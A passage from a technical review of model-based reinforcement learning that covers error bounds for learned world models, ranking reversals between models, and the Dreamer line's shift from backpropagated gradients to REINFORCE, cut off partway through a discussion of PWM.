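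Designers can keep model errors out of the critic's training by training it on real transitions and using the model only for the actor. Amos and colleagues do this, and they also tested agents whose critic targets came from the model. Those agents kept pace at first, but their performance later declined gradually, and on the more complex tasks a slightly inaccurate model could stop improvement altogether. They concluded that evaluating a policy can be much more sensitive to model error than improving it, even over short rollouts. Their likely explanation is that as the store of recorded experience grew, the model was updated on recent transitions less often, so its error on the states that mattered slowly rose. Clavera and colleagues train the critic on a mixture of visited and imagined states. Dreamer has more reason to use imagined returns throughout, because its rollouts follow the current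 actor, while old recordings contain only the behavior of earlier actors.

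## What theorems say about optimizing in an imperfect model

Wrong slopes and drifting rollouts change the actor's update, but a different kind of argument is needed to show how much reward the finished policy can lose. Several theorems give an upper bound on that loss. Some depend only on how far the model is from the real environment, so they apply to any optimizer, including an actor trained in imagination or a decision-time planner. Theorems about the noise and bias of a gradient apply only to actors trained with that gradient.

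### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh published the simulation lemma in 2002, in work on efficient exploration. It compares the returns of one fixed policy in two environments, here the real one and the model. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in predicted reward at any state, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. If a walker falls with probability 0.01 at a step where the model predicts 0.005, that share is 0.005. The policy's values in reality and in the model, $V$ and $\hat V$, then satisfy

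$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Reward errors add at most $\epsilon_R$ to the value error at each step, and together these make up the first term. A wrong transition can change all the reward that follows it, by up to 1/(1 − γ), and this can happen at every step, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the transition term.

The lemma's bound can be very loose. With a discount of 0.997 and fall rates of 0.01 in reality and 0.005 in the model, the walker's imagined value was about 125, which is 48 above its true value. The lemma's bound on that gap is 554, although no return in this task can exceed 333.

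Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the looseness to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They tracked the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the real and the imagined distribution over states have in common. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. This gives

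$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The new limit for the walker is 208, and no smaller limit would hold in general because some environments reach this one. For example, a walker that never falls in reality but falls with probability 0.005 per step in the model has a true value of 333 and an imagined value of 125. The model error here has the same effect as lowering the discount from 0.997 to 0.992.

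### What an optimizer can lose

The lemma concerns a fixed policy, but an optimizer picks its policy by looking at the model. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best policy in the model. Lobel and Parr split the loss from using $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \big(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

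The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the model. The first term is how much the model undervalues the truly best policy, and the last is the return gap of $\hat\pi$. If $B$ is the bound from the simulation lemma, the first and last terms are each at most $B$, so the loss is at most $2B$.

The argument holds however $\hat\pi$ was found. It also covers planners, because a planner is a policy that maps each state to the first action of its plan. If training or search falls short of the best imagined return by η, the middle part can be as large as η and the bound becomes $2B + \eta$. More training or a wider search reduces η but not $B$. A planner with a short horizon and no critic may have a large η even with a perfect model.

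$B$ can be large even when a world model's training loss is small, because $B$ must cover the largest error over all states, while the training loss averages over recorded ones. The proof only needs $B$ to cover states that its policies can reach, but one of those policies is $\hat\pi$, which the optimizer chose for its high imagined return. A model with tiny errors on its dataset may have large ones in the states $\hat\pi$ visits, and the loss in return can then be large without violating the theorem.

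### Separating reward errors from dynamics errors

The simulation lemma measures dynamics error by how much probability the model puts on the wrong next states. This suits environments with a modest number of distinct states but can be useless in continuous control. If the model puts the walker's hip a millimetre from its true position, and both the model and the true dynamics are deterministic, the two distributions don't overlap and δ is 1. Timor and colleagues instead define $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ as the largest distance between the true and predicted next states, and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}$ as the largest error of the reward predictor.

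They also need to know how fast small differences grow, and for this they use Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. With constants $L_f$ for the dynamics, $L_r$ for the reward and $L_\pi$ for the policy, the gap between real return $J$ and imagined return $\hat J$ satisfies

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} + \frac{(1+L_\pi)\,\gamma L_r}{1-\gamma G}\;\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}\right), \qquad G = L_f(1+L_\pi), \quad \gamma G < 1$$

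The proof compares two trajectories that start in the same state, one in reality and one in the model. At each step, the distance between them grows by at most a factor of $G$, which includes the effect of the policy acting differently in the two states, and the new prediction error adds at most $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. The condition on the right keeps the discounted sum of these distances finite.

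With γ = 0.9, $L_f$ = 0.5 and $L_r$ = 1, the coefficient of the reward error is 10 whatever the policy. The coefficient of the dynamics error depends heavily on it:

| Lipschitz constant of the policy | Coefficient of the dynamics error |
|---|---|
| 0 (the same action everywhere) | 16 |
| 0.5 | 42 |
| 1 | 180 |
| 1.2 | 1,980 |
| 1.23 or more | No limit, because the condition fails |

Under a constant policy, the two walkers stay within $2\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ of each other. With $L_\pi = 1$, the distance between them can grow by another $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$ at every step.

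This is some support for smooth amortized policies. An actor whose torques change gently with the state has a smaller upper bound on its return gap than one whose torques change abruptly. A planner can jump between two very different plans after a tiny change in the state, which makes its Lipschitz constant infinite. But an actor network isn't necessarily smooth, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the gap itself is smaller. It doesn't prove that the policy is better either, as the constant policy in the first row shows.

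Lipschitz constants also ignore whether a response shrinks or amplifies an error. Let the next state be $s + a$ and the policy be $a = -0.9s$, which pushes the state back toward zero. The policy removes nine tenths of any deviation at each step, so the distance between reality and model stays below $1.12\,\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. But the formula has $G = 1.9$, so it gives no upper bound when $\gamma = 0.9$. Walking controllers mostly apply this kind of corrective feedback, which raises $G$ and so weakens the bound.

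The condition is also hard to meet at the discounts that large agents use. With γ = 0.997, $L_f$ must be below about 1.003 even if the policy ignores the state. A small difference in lean between two walkers grows as they topple, so locomotion probably breaks the condition for any policy. Timor and colleagues leave open the case where the condition fails.

The inequality held in all 525 tested combinations of an environment, a policy and a perturbed model. The median ratio of the ceiling to the actual gap was about 29 on the 375 linear-quadratic problems, where the dynamics are linear and the reward quadratic, and about 286 on the 150 synthetic problems. In a few combinations, the gap came within 0.1 percent of the ceiling. However, the tested policies were not optimized against the perturbed model. An actor that has had many updates to find favourable errors might have a gap closer to the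 ceiling than these medians suggest.

Separating the two errors is useful in practice because transitions and reward labels can cost different amounts. Timor and colleagues fitted networks to a synthetic environment with a 12-dimensional state and found that the mean squared error fell as the number of samples to the power −0.96 for the reward predictor and −0.11 for the dynamics. Doubling the data therefore roughly halved the reward error and cut the dynamics error by about 7 percent. They attribute the difference to the reward being a single number, and they expect the exact ratio to vary with dimensions and architecture. On linear-quadratic problems, their formula for the best division of a budget gave a result about 2,000 times too high with worst-case Lipschitz constants. It worked well with the measured sensitivity of the return, which is hard to obtain for a large agent.

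They recommend learning representations in which the dynamics, reward and policy have low Lipschitz constants. Their proof uses the constants of the true dynamics and reward, which training cannot change, but swapping the true and learned models in the proof gives a bound that uses the learned networks' constants instead. They acknowledge that smoothing a learned model may raise its error. The bound therefore drops only if the coefficient on the error falls by more than the error rises.

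### Two models that rank policies in opposite order

An optimizer has no use for the exact return of a policy as long as the model puts policies in the right order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on this. Two transition models are exploitable, for a given reward function and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

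where $J_{\mathcal T}$ is the return under one model and $J_{\mathcal T'}$ the return under the other. No optimizer appears in the definition. A pair of models counts as exploitable even if no training run ever finds the two policies, so "ranking reversal" is a more exact name for the property.

A small case from the paper's proofs, retold for the walker, shows a reversal at its worst. The walker earns 1 per upright step and can use a short or a long stride. In reality the short stride is safe and the long one causes a fall with probability 0.05 per step. The model has learned the two the wrong way round. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

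| Policy | Realized return | Imagined return |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short stride | 10 | 6.9 |
| Always the long stride | 6.9 | 10 |

Any competent optimizer of imagined return picks the long stride. Its imagined return is 10 and its real return is 6.9, so the return gap is 3.1. The loss against the short stride is also 3.1. A model error of five percentage points per step has reduced the return by almost a third.

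The central theorem is that such reversals are almost unavoidable. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and a set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes at least one policy along with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. If each model's returns vary across the set, and the two models do not rank all its policies identically, then they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

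The result follows from comparing the two models' gradients. At any policy, a model's gradient is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises its return fastest. Unless the two gradients point in the same direction, some direction raises one return and lowers the other, and a small step each way along it gives two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the gradients point in the same direction throughout an open set of policies, they do so everywhere, because returns are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and such functions cannot agree in one region and differ in another. The models then rank all policies the same way. The result also holds when the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

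Optimization can still raise the realized return when the theorem applies. Suppose an actor has two weights, the true gradient is (1, 0) and the model's is (0.99, 0.14), about 8 degrees off. A small step along (−0.1, 1) is a reversal, because it lowers the realized return and raises the imagined one. Gradient ascent instead moves along (0.99, 0.14), which raises the realized return almost as fast as the best possible step would. Nearly any model error, even a slight one, creates reversals, so their existence is weak evidence about the model's quality. They become harmful when the optimizer has used up the steps that raise both returns and the remaining imagined gains no longer raise the realized return.

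The proof also does not strictly cover a neural actor, because Dreamer's states are continuous and a network with fewer weights than free action probabilities cannot produce every nearby policy. The local part of the argument still applies, since it requires only that returns be differentiable in the actor's weights and that the two gradients differ in direction.

Exploitation is less of a problem for a finite list of policies than the paper suggests. The paper argues that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", and its example is a task with three policies for which no interesting unexploitable pair of models exists. But every possible transition model ranks those three policies in the same order, so exploitation cannot happen in that example. The simulation lemma also gives finite lists a simple protection. If the smallest nonzero difference in realized return between two policies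 on the list is $g$, a model whose return errors all stay below $g/2$ cannot reverse the order of any pair. An actor with continuous weights has no such smallest difference, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### Exploitation and reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking in 2022 as the same reversal, but with two reward functions in place of two transition models. They showed that it is nearly unavoidable when the policy set contains an open set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* recovers their theorem as a special case, because its proof depends only on the shape of the return functions, not on why they differ.

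A new proof was needed because the older method relies on return being linear in the rewards, and return is not linear in the transition probabilities. Whenever a wrong transition model reverses the ranking of two policies, one can construct a wrong reward function that also reverses their ranking in the real environment. This function rewards each state and action according to how much more often the second policy visits it than the first. However, some reversals caused by a wrong reward function cannot be caused by a wrong transition model. For example, a reward function that rewards only action 1 and one that rewards only action 2 give opposite rankings of the policy that always takes action 1 and the policy that always takes action 2. No change to the transition model can reverse the ranking of these policies, because neither the rewards nor the policies depend on the state.

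Dreamer learns both its reward predictor and its dynamics, so both kinds of reversal can affect it. Neither theorem covers critic errors other than those inherited from the model.

### The safe horizon

A reversal of a thousandth of a point rarely matters, so the paper also defines a graded version. Two models are ε-exploitable if each prefers its own policy by more than ε. With the two strides the margin is 3.1 on both sides. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest misplaced probability of δ, no reversal larger than ε can occur on any set of policies as long as

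$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps of reward count, and $H$ is the safe horizon. The proof adds the errors of the two policies. If the two models rank the policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, at least one policy's return must be off by more than ε. Lobel and Parr's limit rules this out at short horizons. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is that the effective horizon should be below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

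For the strides, where δ = 0.05, guaranteeing that no reversal exceeds one step's reward requires an effective horizon of at most 5.5, or a discount of about 0.82. Dreamer 3's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333, where the same guarantee requires δ below about 9 in a million. A learned model of a complicated environment is unlikely to be that accurate at its worst state. Dreamer still exceeds the safe horizon when its imagined rollouts are cut to 16 steps, because the critic estimates the return after that and learns its values from the same model. Lowering the discount would bring Dreamer within the safe horizon, but the agent would then optimize for a nearer future than its designers want.

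Within the safe horizon, $B$ is at most ε, so by the factor-of-two argument the best policy in the model loses at most 2ε, whether a planner or an actor finds it.

Actual reversals can be much smaller than the formula allows. The paper compares actual reversals with the formula's maximum on a three-state task at γ = 0.9, using policies that vary along a single parameter. One pair of models with δ = 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66, while the tight formula allows 8.79. Another pair with δ = 0.64 had a reversal of 4.35, while the formula allows 8.52. A third pair with δ = 0.14 had no reversal, because its second model was the first blended with random movement, which changed all the returns but kept their order. The worst-case size of a model's errors thus predicts little about reversals unless we know which policies the errors favour, so the return gap needs to be measured directly for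 trained agents.

### Rough models and long rollouts

The results so far do not depend on how an actor computes its update. The pathwise gradient adds a difficulty of its own, because it multiplies many Jacobians together. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* bounds the variance of this gradient for a rollout of $h$ steps, averaged over $N$ rollouts:

$$\text{variance} = O\!\left(\frac{h^4}{N}\,\tilde L_{\hat f}^{\,4h}\,\tilde L_{\pi}^{\,4h}\left[\Big(\frac{1-\gamma^h}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2 + \gamma^{2h}\right]\right)$$

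Here $\tilde L_{\hat f}$ and $\tilde L_\pi$ are the Lipschitz constants of the learned model and the policy, each replaced by 1 if smaller. The rollout length appears in the exponent. If the model's constant is 1.1 and the policy's is at most 1, the exponential factor is about 3 for 3 steps and about 300 for 15 steps. The bound therefore allows about a hundred times more noise at 15 steps than at 3, and the factor $h^4$ increases this further.

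The paper bounds the bias in a similar way. The error in the model's slopes gets a weight that grows with the rollout, while the error in the critic's slopes gets a discount factor that shrinks with it. If the true dynamics, the model and the policy all have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, the best rollout length is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_v}{\epsilon_f+\epsilon_v}$$

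where $\epsilon_f$ is the slope error of the model and $\epsilon_v$ that of the critic. An accurate model favours long rollouts and an accurate critic favours short ones. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the formula indicates a direction and cannot set a number of steps.

Spectral normalization, the remedy that follows from the bounds, divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. This keeps the Lipschitz constants of the model and policy at or below 1. On simulated robots without it, gradient variance exploded as rollouts got longer, and training became unreliable at 10 steps on a two-legged walker and 15 on a hopper. With it, training stayed reliable at those lengths on both tasks.

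Smoothing the model adds gradient bias when the real dynamics are rough, as they are when a foot hits the ground. The paper tested this in a differentiable simulator, where the true gradient is available for comparison. The smoothed model had more gradient bias than the ordinary one but still produced better policies. In those locomotion tasks, variance was a bigger obstacle to pathwise training than bias. The theorem doesn't predict which is the bigger obstacle, and the answer could differ on tasks where contact matters more.

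Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* that stiff or discontinuous physics can undermine gradients computed from a simulator's own derivatives, through bias or variance. In a one-step example of the bias, the walker lifts its foot to a height drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.1, and it earns 1 if the foot clears a kerb at 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The true slope of the expected reward with respect to the mean is 2.42. But the reward is flat on both sides of the kerb, so its derivative is 0 at every height the walker draws. The pathwise gradient averages these derivatives, so it is 0 for any number of draws. REINFORCE uses the rewards rather than their derivatives, and its estimates average 2.42.

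A learned model is a continuous network, so it will replace the jump with a steep ramp, say from 0 to 1 over a height difference of 0.001. The pathwise gradient now has the right average, but nearly every draw still gives 0, and about one in 400 lands on the ramp and gives 1,000. Estimating the average to within about 0.1 takes some 240,000 draws, compared with about 2,400 for REINFORCE with the mean reward as a baseline. Learning the model has removed the bias but left a gradient with high variance. A wider ramp would reduce the variance but misplace the kerb a little.

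Suh and colleagues proposed mixing the REINFORCE and pathwise gradients with a weight between 0 and 1. Doing this well requires knowing when the pathwise gradient is untrustworthy. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) found that an earlier test for discontinuities, based on a confidence interval around the noisy REINFORCE gradient, needs many samples and tuning for each task. It offers a lighter test with a single setting. On robotics control tasks, weighting each gradient at each step by the inverse of its variance gave strong results without any test. This rule would give REINFORCE about 99 percent of the weight on the steep ramp, but it would fail on the true jump, where the pathwise draws are all 0 and their zero variance makes them look reliable. The paper concludes that detecting discontinuities helps in controlled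 studies but that controlling variance often matters more in practice, which agrees with the spectral normalization results.

### Noise and bias under REINFORCE

REINFORCE never multiplies Jacobians, so these exponential factors do not apply to it. What it depends on is the rewards it receives. Independent reward noise with mean zero leaves its gradient unbiased, and Timor and colleagues prove that noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises the gradient's variance by at most

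$$\frac{\sigma^2 H\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

for $K$ rollouts of $H$ steps, where $W^2$ is a measure of how sensitive the log-probability of an action is to the actor's weights. Twice as many rollouts halve the extra variance. If people supply the reward labels, it can therefore pay to buy many cheap, noisy ones, provided that doubling the price of a label cuts its noise variance by less than half.

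A systematic error behaves differently. Let $b(s,a)$ be the amount by which the reward predictor overrates an action, and let $B_H(\theta)$ be the total of these errors, discounted, that the policy with weights θ expects to collect in a rollout. The mean squared error of the averaged gradient is then

$$\frac{\text{variance of one rollout's gradient}}{K} + \big\|\nabla_\theta B_H(\theta)\big\|^2$$

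The second term does not contain $K$. Suppose a lunge really earns 0.05 less than a normal stride, and the reward predictor overrates it by 0.10. The slope of expected reward with respect to the probability of lunging is then −0.05 in reality and +0.05 under the predictor. An estimate of the slope from a few rollouts might have the right sign by luck, but an estimate from a million rollouts will be almost exactly +0.05, and the actor will learn to lunge.

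The proof assumes that trajectories come from the true dynamics and that only the rewards are wrong. In imagination the dynamics are also learned, and their errors add a bias of the same kind.

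## Experiments that swap backpropagation for REINFORCE in imagination

The theorems do not determine which gradient trains the better actor, because that depends on how rough the learned model is and how much noise training can average away. A clean experiment would freeze one world model, train one actor with the pathwise gradient and another with REINFORCE, and compare them. The Dreamer agents come fairly close to this. The first version used the pathwise gradient, later versions used REINFORCE for some tasks and then for all of them, and the most recent one leaves the size of the imagined return out of the actor's update.

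### A loss with both gradients in it

The first Dreamer's actor loss is the negative sum of the lambda-returns over an imagined rollout, and its designers minimized it by backpropagation alone. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, gave Dreamer 2 a loss that contains both gradients:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\Big[-\rho\,\ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;\mathrm{sg}\big(R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)\big) \;-\; (1-\rho)\,R^\lambda_t \;-\; \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\Big]$$

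The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The term weighted by ρ is therefore REINFORCE, with the critic's value as its baseline. The term weighted by 1 − ρ has no stop-gradient, so its gradient flows back through the critic, the reward predictor and the dynamics to the actions. The last term is the actor's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. It replaced the noise that the first Dreamer added to its actions for exploration.

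Suppose an imagined knee torque leads to a lambda-return of 9.30 in a state that the critic values at 9.00. The advantage is the difference, 0.30. With ρ = 1, training makes that torque more probable, by an amount proportional to the advantage. With ρ = 0, training does not use the advantage, and instead uses the networks' gradients to move the torque in the direction predicted to increase the lambda-return.

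Dreamer 2 imagines 15 steps and sets λ to 0.95, so the estimate that runs to the end of the rollout gets about half the weight in the first state's lambda-return. Backpropagating from that estimate to the first action means multiplying the Jacobians of all the steps in between. In Atari games, the gradient must also pass through two kinds of discrete random samples, the action and the latent code, which has 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Hafner and colleagues used straight-through gradients for both.

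### The Atari ablation

Hafner and colleagues removed one component at a time from a slightly earlier version of Dreamer 2, which trained its actor on a mixture of REINFORCE and backpropagated gradients. They trained a separate agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. They normalized scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a professional game tester, and counted scores within 5 percent of each other as ties.

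With straight-through gradients alone, the agent did better than the mixture on 5 games, worse on 44 and about the same on 6. The median score fell from 1.64 to 0.69. Only one other ablation lowered the median further, to 0.04, by stopping the image reconstruction loss from shaping the latent state. Hafner and colleagues warn that a median ignores how badly an agent does on nearly half the games. They prefer to average each game's score as a fraction of the human world record, capped at the record, and this average fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

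Removing the straight-through gradient made much less difference than removing REINFORCE. With REINFORCE alone, the agent beat the mixture on 18 games, lost on 24 and tied on 13. The straight-through gradient did no general harm when combined with REINFORCE, and it helped substantially on *James Bond* and *Seaquest*. Hafner and colleagues still chose pure REINFORCE for the final Atari agent because the mixture brought little or no benefit in their later tuning. Changing both the mixture and the entropy weight on a schedule during training raised the median from 2.15 to 2.64 but left the capped average at 0.28.

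They conjecture that the straight-through gradient, which is biased but has low variance, helps an actor start learning, and that REINFORCE, which is unbiased but has high variance, helps it converge to a better solution. This fits the data, but so do two other explanations. Atari rewards often change abruptly, depending for example on whether a shot hits, and gradients carry little information about such jumps even when the estimator is unbiased. The gradients could also lower the score by leading the actor to states that the model or critic overrates.

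If the straight-through gradient was too biased to be useful, imagined return should have stalled along with the game score, whereas if the actor was exploiting model errors, imagined return should have kept rising while the score did not. Records of imagined return could therefore help to distinguish these explanations, but the ablation compares only game scores. It shows that the straight-through gradient alone trains poor Atari players, but not that model exploitation was the reason.

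### The opposite result for continuous control

For tasks with continuous actions, Hafner and colleagues found backpropagation substantially better than REINFORCE and set ρ to 0. With that setting, Dreamer 2 learned from camera images alone to make a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions stand up and walk. They believed this was the first published solution of that task from pixels. They published no REINFORCE scores on the control tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown. They also changed the entropy weight, from 0.001 for Atari to 0.0001 for control and 0.00001 for the humanoid.

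This result narrows down what went wrong in Atari. Hafner and colleagues describe changing the humanoid's actor to draw torques from a continuous distribution, but they describe no change to the discrete latent codes. Backpropagation in the control tasks apparently still needed the straight-through gradient to pass through each imagined state, and it worked well. So a biased gradient through the latent state is not enough to make an actor fail. The games' discrete actions or abrupt events are more likely causes, though the humanoid task differs from Atari games in many other ways.

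### Two texts of Dreamer 3

Hafner and colleagues changed the actor between two versions of the Dreamer 3 paper. In the first text, from January 2023, Hafner and colleagues follow Dreamer 2, with backpropagation for continuous actions and REINFORCE for discrete ones. In the 2024 revision, Hafner and colleagues use REINFORCE for both, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{R^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\right)\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t) + \eta\,\mathrm{H}[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\right]$$

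Here $S$ is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the imagined returns, smoothed over time. If $S$ is 6, the torque with an advantage of 0.30 gets a weight of 0.05. Dividing by $S$ lets the same entropy weight, 0.0003, work for tasks whose rewards differ greatly in size. When $S$ is below 1, the advantage is not divided, so that noise in tiny returns is not magnified.

Readers who know different Dreamer 3 texts will describe different agents. *PWM* (Georgiev, Giridhar and colleagues, 2025), whose own agent backpropagates through its world model, classes Dreamer 3's actor as zeroth-order (trained without derivatives of the model) in its experiments and as first-order (trained with them) in its review of related work. Some open-source reimplementations still backpropagate for continuous actions, as the first Dreamer 3 text prescribes. A score labelled "Dreamer 3" on a control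 task is therefore poor evidence for either kind of gradient unless the code is known.

The two versions are not a controlled test of the swap either, because the revision also doubled the weight of the loss that trains the dynamics predictor, trained the critic on recorded trajectories as well as imagined ones, and raised the largest model from 200 to 400 million parameters. Both versions report the best results to date on the same two control benchmarks, one with 18 tasks that provide direct readings of the body's state and one with 20 tasks that provide images. REINFORCE was evidently good enough for continuous control in Dreamer 3, which was unexpected given the experience with Dreamer 2.

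The Minecraft results give an idea of how much such changes can matter. Both versions of the paper train the Minecraft actor by REINFORCE because its actions are discrete. In the first version, 24 of 40 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and in the revision every run did. The estimator is the same in both, so it cannot explain the improvement. A difference between the two versions on a control task could just as easily come from something other than the estimator.

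The ablations in the first text cover four variants of the actor that change how returns are scaled or how the actor's randomness is controlled, so they don't isolate the estimator. The ablations in the main text of the revision, on 14 tasks, test the normalization and balancing techniques and the signals that shape the latent state.

### Dreamer 4 and the sign of the advantage

Once Dreamer 4's actor has learned to imitate the recorded players, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* improves it in imagination with an objective called PMPO. It sorts the imagined states into a set $\mathcal D^+$, where the advantage is zero or more, and a set $\mathcal D^-$, where it is negative:

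$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\underset{\mathcal D^+}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\ln\pi(a\mid s) + (1-\alpha)\,\underset{\mathcal D^-}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\ln\pi(a\mid s) + \beta\,\underset{\text{all states}}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big]$$

With α = 0.5, the loss gives equal weight to making actions that beat the critic's estimate more probable and making actions that fell short less probable, however many actions are in each group. How far an action beat the estimate makes no difference. The third term, with β = 0.3, penalizes the actor for departing from the behavioural prior, a frozen copy of the policy trained by imitation.

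Dreamer 4 uses only the sign of the advantage because it learns 20 Minecraft tasks at once, and their returns may differ in scale. Using the sign removes the need for normalization and gives every task equal weight.

PMPO uses only the sign of the advantage, which also limits the damage from a few large errors but magnifies the damage from many small ones. Suppose three imagined actions have advantages of 0.1, 0.2 and 6, and the 6 comes from a critic error. REINFORCE would give the third action 95 percent of the total weight, while PMPO would give it a third. If the reward predictor instead overrates a lunge just enough to turn its advantage from −0.05 into +0.05, REINFORCE barely raises the lunge's probability, while PMPO raises it as much as it would for an excellent action.

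Another consequence is that PMPO does not follow the gradient of the imagined return, unlike the pathwise gradient and REINFORCE, which both follow it on average. An action that gains 10 in one rollout out of ten and loses 1 in the other nine has an average advantage of +0.1, so REINFORCE makes it more probable. In a batch with as many positive as negative advantages, PMPO lowers the action's probability nine times for each time it raises it. This would protect the actor from a world model that occasionally predicts a large gain that isn't real, but it would also discourage risky actions that are in fact beneficial on average.

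Dreamer 4 uses the penalty KL[π‖prior], which reverses the order of the two policies in the original PMPO penalty, to keep the actor closer to reasonable behaviour. Take a state with two possible actions, where the prior gives one of them a probability of 0.001 and the actor gives each a probability of 0.5. Dreamer 4's penalty is 2.76, and the original order gives 0.69. If the prior's probability for the rare action falls to one in a million, Dreamer 4's penalty rises to 6.2 and the other stays at 0.69. Dreamer 4's penalty grows without limit as the prior's probability for an action the actor still takes approaches zero. The recorded players almost never took such actions, so the world model has the least data about them.

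Half of Dreamer 4's training sequences are chosen because they accomplish one of the tasks. As another precaution, the paper trains the imitation policy on these sequences but excludes them from the dynamics loss "to avoid optimistic generations". A dynamics model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often, and the actor would learn from the inflated returns regardless of which gradient it used.

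### Why the designers gave up backpropagation

The bias of the straight-through gradient is a good reason to avoid it, and the noise of REINFORCE is easy to reduce in imagination. Dreamer 2 runs 2,500 imagined rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor. Over a full Atari run, its actor learns from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real inputs. Averaging over so many rollouts reduces the noise in REINFORCE but not the bias of the straight-through gradient.

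Hafner and colleagues emphasize that Dreamer 3 handles every domain with one configuration, and a single estimator suits that aim. But the aim cannot be the whole reason for using a single estimator, because the first version of the paper already ran every benchmark with fixed hyperparameters and chose the estimator by action type.

Dreamer 4 probably avoids backpropagating through its dynamics model partly to save computation, though this is an inference from its design. The dynamics model has 1.6 billion parameters and runs four times for each imagined frame. A rollout of 16 frames, as long as Dreamer 3's, would take 64 runs, and backpropagation would have to store or recompute the intermediate results of all of them. PMPO needs no derivatives of the dynamics. Dreamer 4 also keeps the large transformer that holds its world model frozen and updates only the small output networks for the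 policy and the value. The paper reports that training the whole transformer brought small additional benefits but took more computation.

Deb and colleagues backpropagated through the denoising steps of a diffusion model, so the technique is possible in principle. But Dreamer 4 would also face the difficulty of discrete actions, as in Atari. Its actor controls the keyboard through 23 on-off choices and the mouse through 121 categories, so a pathwise gradient would have to be a straight-through gradient.

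Model exploitation is the weakest of the candidate reasons for switching to REINFORCE. With REINFORCE, the actor no longer depends on incorrect gradients from the learned models, but it still favours overrated states because it maximises the same imagined return. In Dreamer 4, the behavioural prior and the selection of training data address over-optimism more directly than the choice of gradient estimator does.

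### SAC-SVG and short rollouts

Outside the Dreamer line, researchers working on simulated robots have continued to use the pathwise gradient. Amos and colleagues' SAC-SVG agent inserts a few steps of a learned dynamics model between the actor and the critic of soft actor-critic, and trains the critic only on real transitions.

With a rollout of zero steps, the agent is soft actor-critic, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. Amos and colleagues reported better final performance than earlier model-based methods on simulated locomotion tasks, including a humanoid. Their agent used a single deterministic model, while other agents needed an ensemble. The benefit depended on keeping rollouts short.

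This comparison shows that using a model's gradients along with a critic's can help. It can't show whether the model's gradients work better than REINFORCE, because the agent uses a pathwise gradient at every rollout length, including zero.

### PWM and the case for smooth models

Georgiev and colleagues make the strongest recent case for backpropagation. Their agent, PWM, uses the world model of TD-MPC2, a decision-time planner that also learns in a latent space. PWM discards the planner and trains an actor by backpropagating the predicted rewards and a final critic value through the model. Georgiev and colleagues argue that a world model used this way should be smooth, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate.

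Their first demonstration has a single parameter. A ball leaves at a fixed speed and a chosen angle, and the aim is to throw it as far as possible. If it flies too low it hits a wall and sticks there, so the distance jumps at certain angles. Georgiev and colleagues fitted two small networks to 1,000 samples of this function. One used ReLU units, which are piecewise linear. The other used SimNorm, which splits a layer's outputs into groups and forces each group to be positive and to sum to 1. They then optimized the angle by gradient steps from the same starting point:

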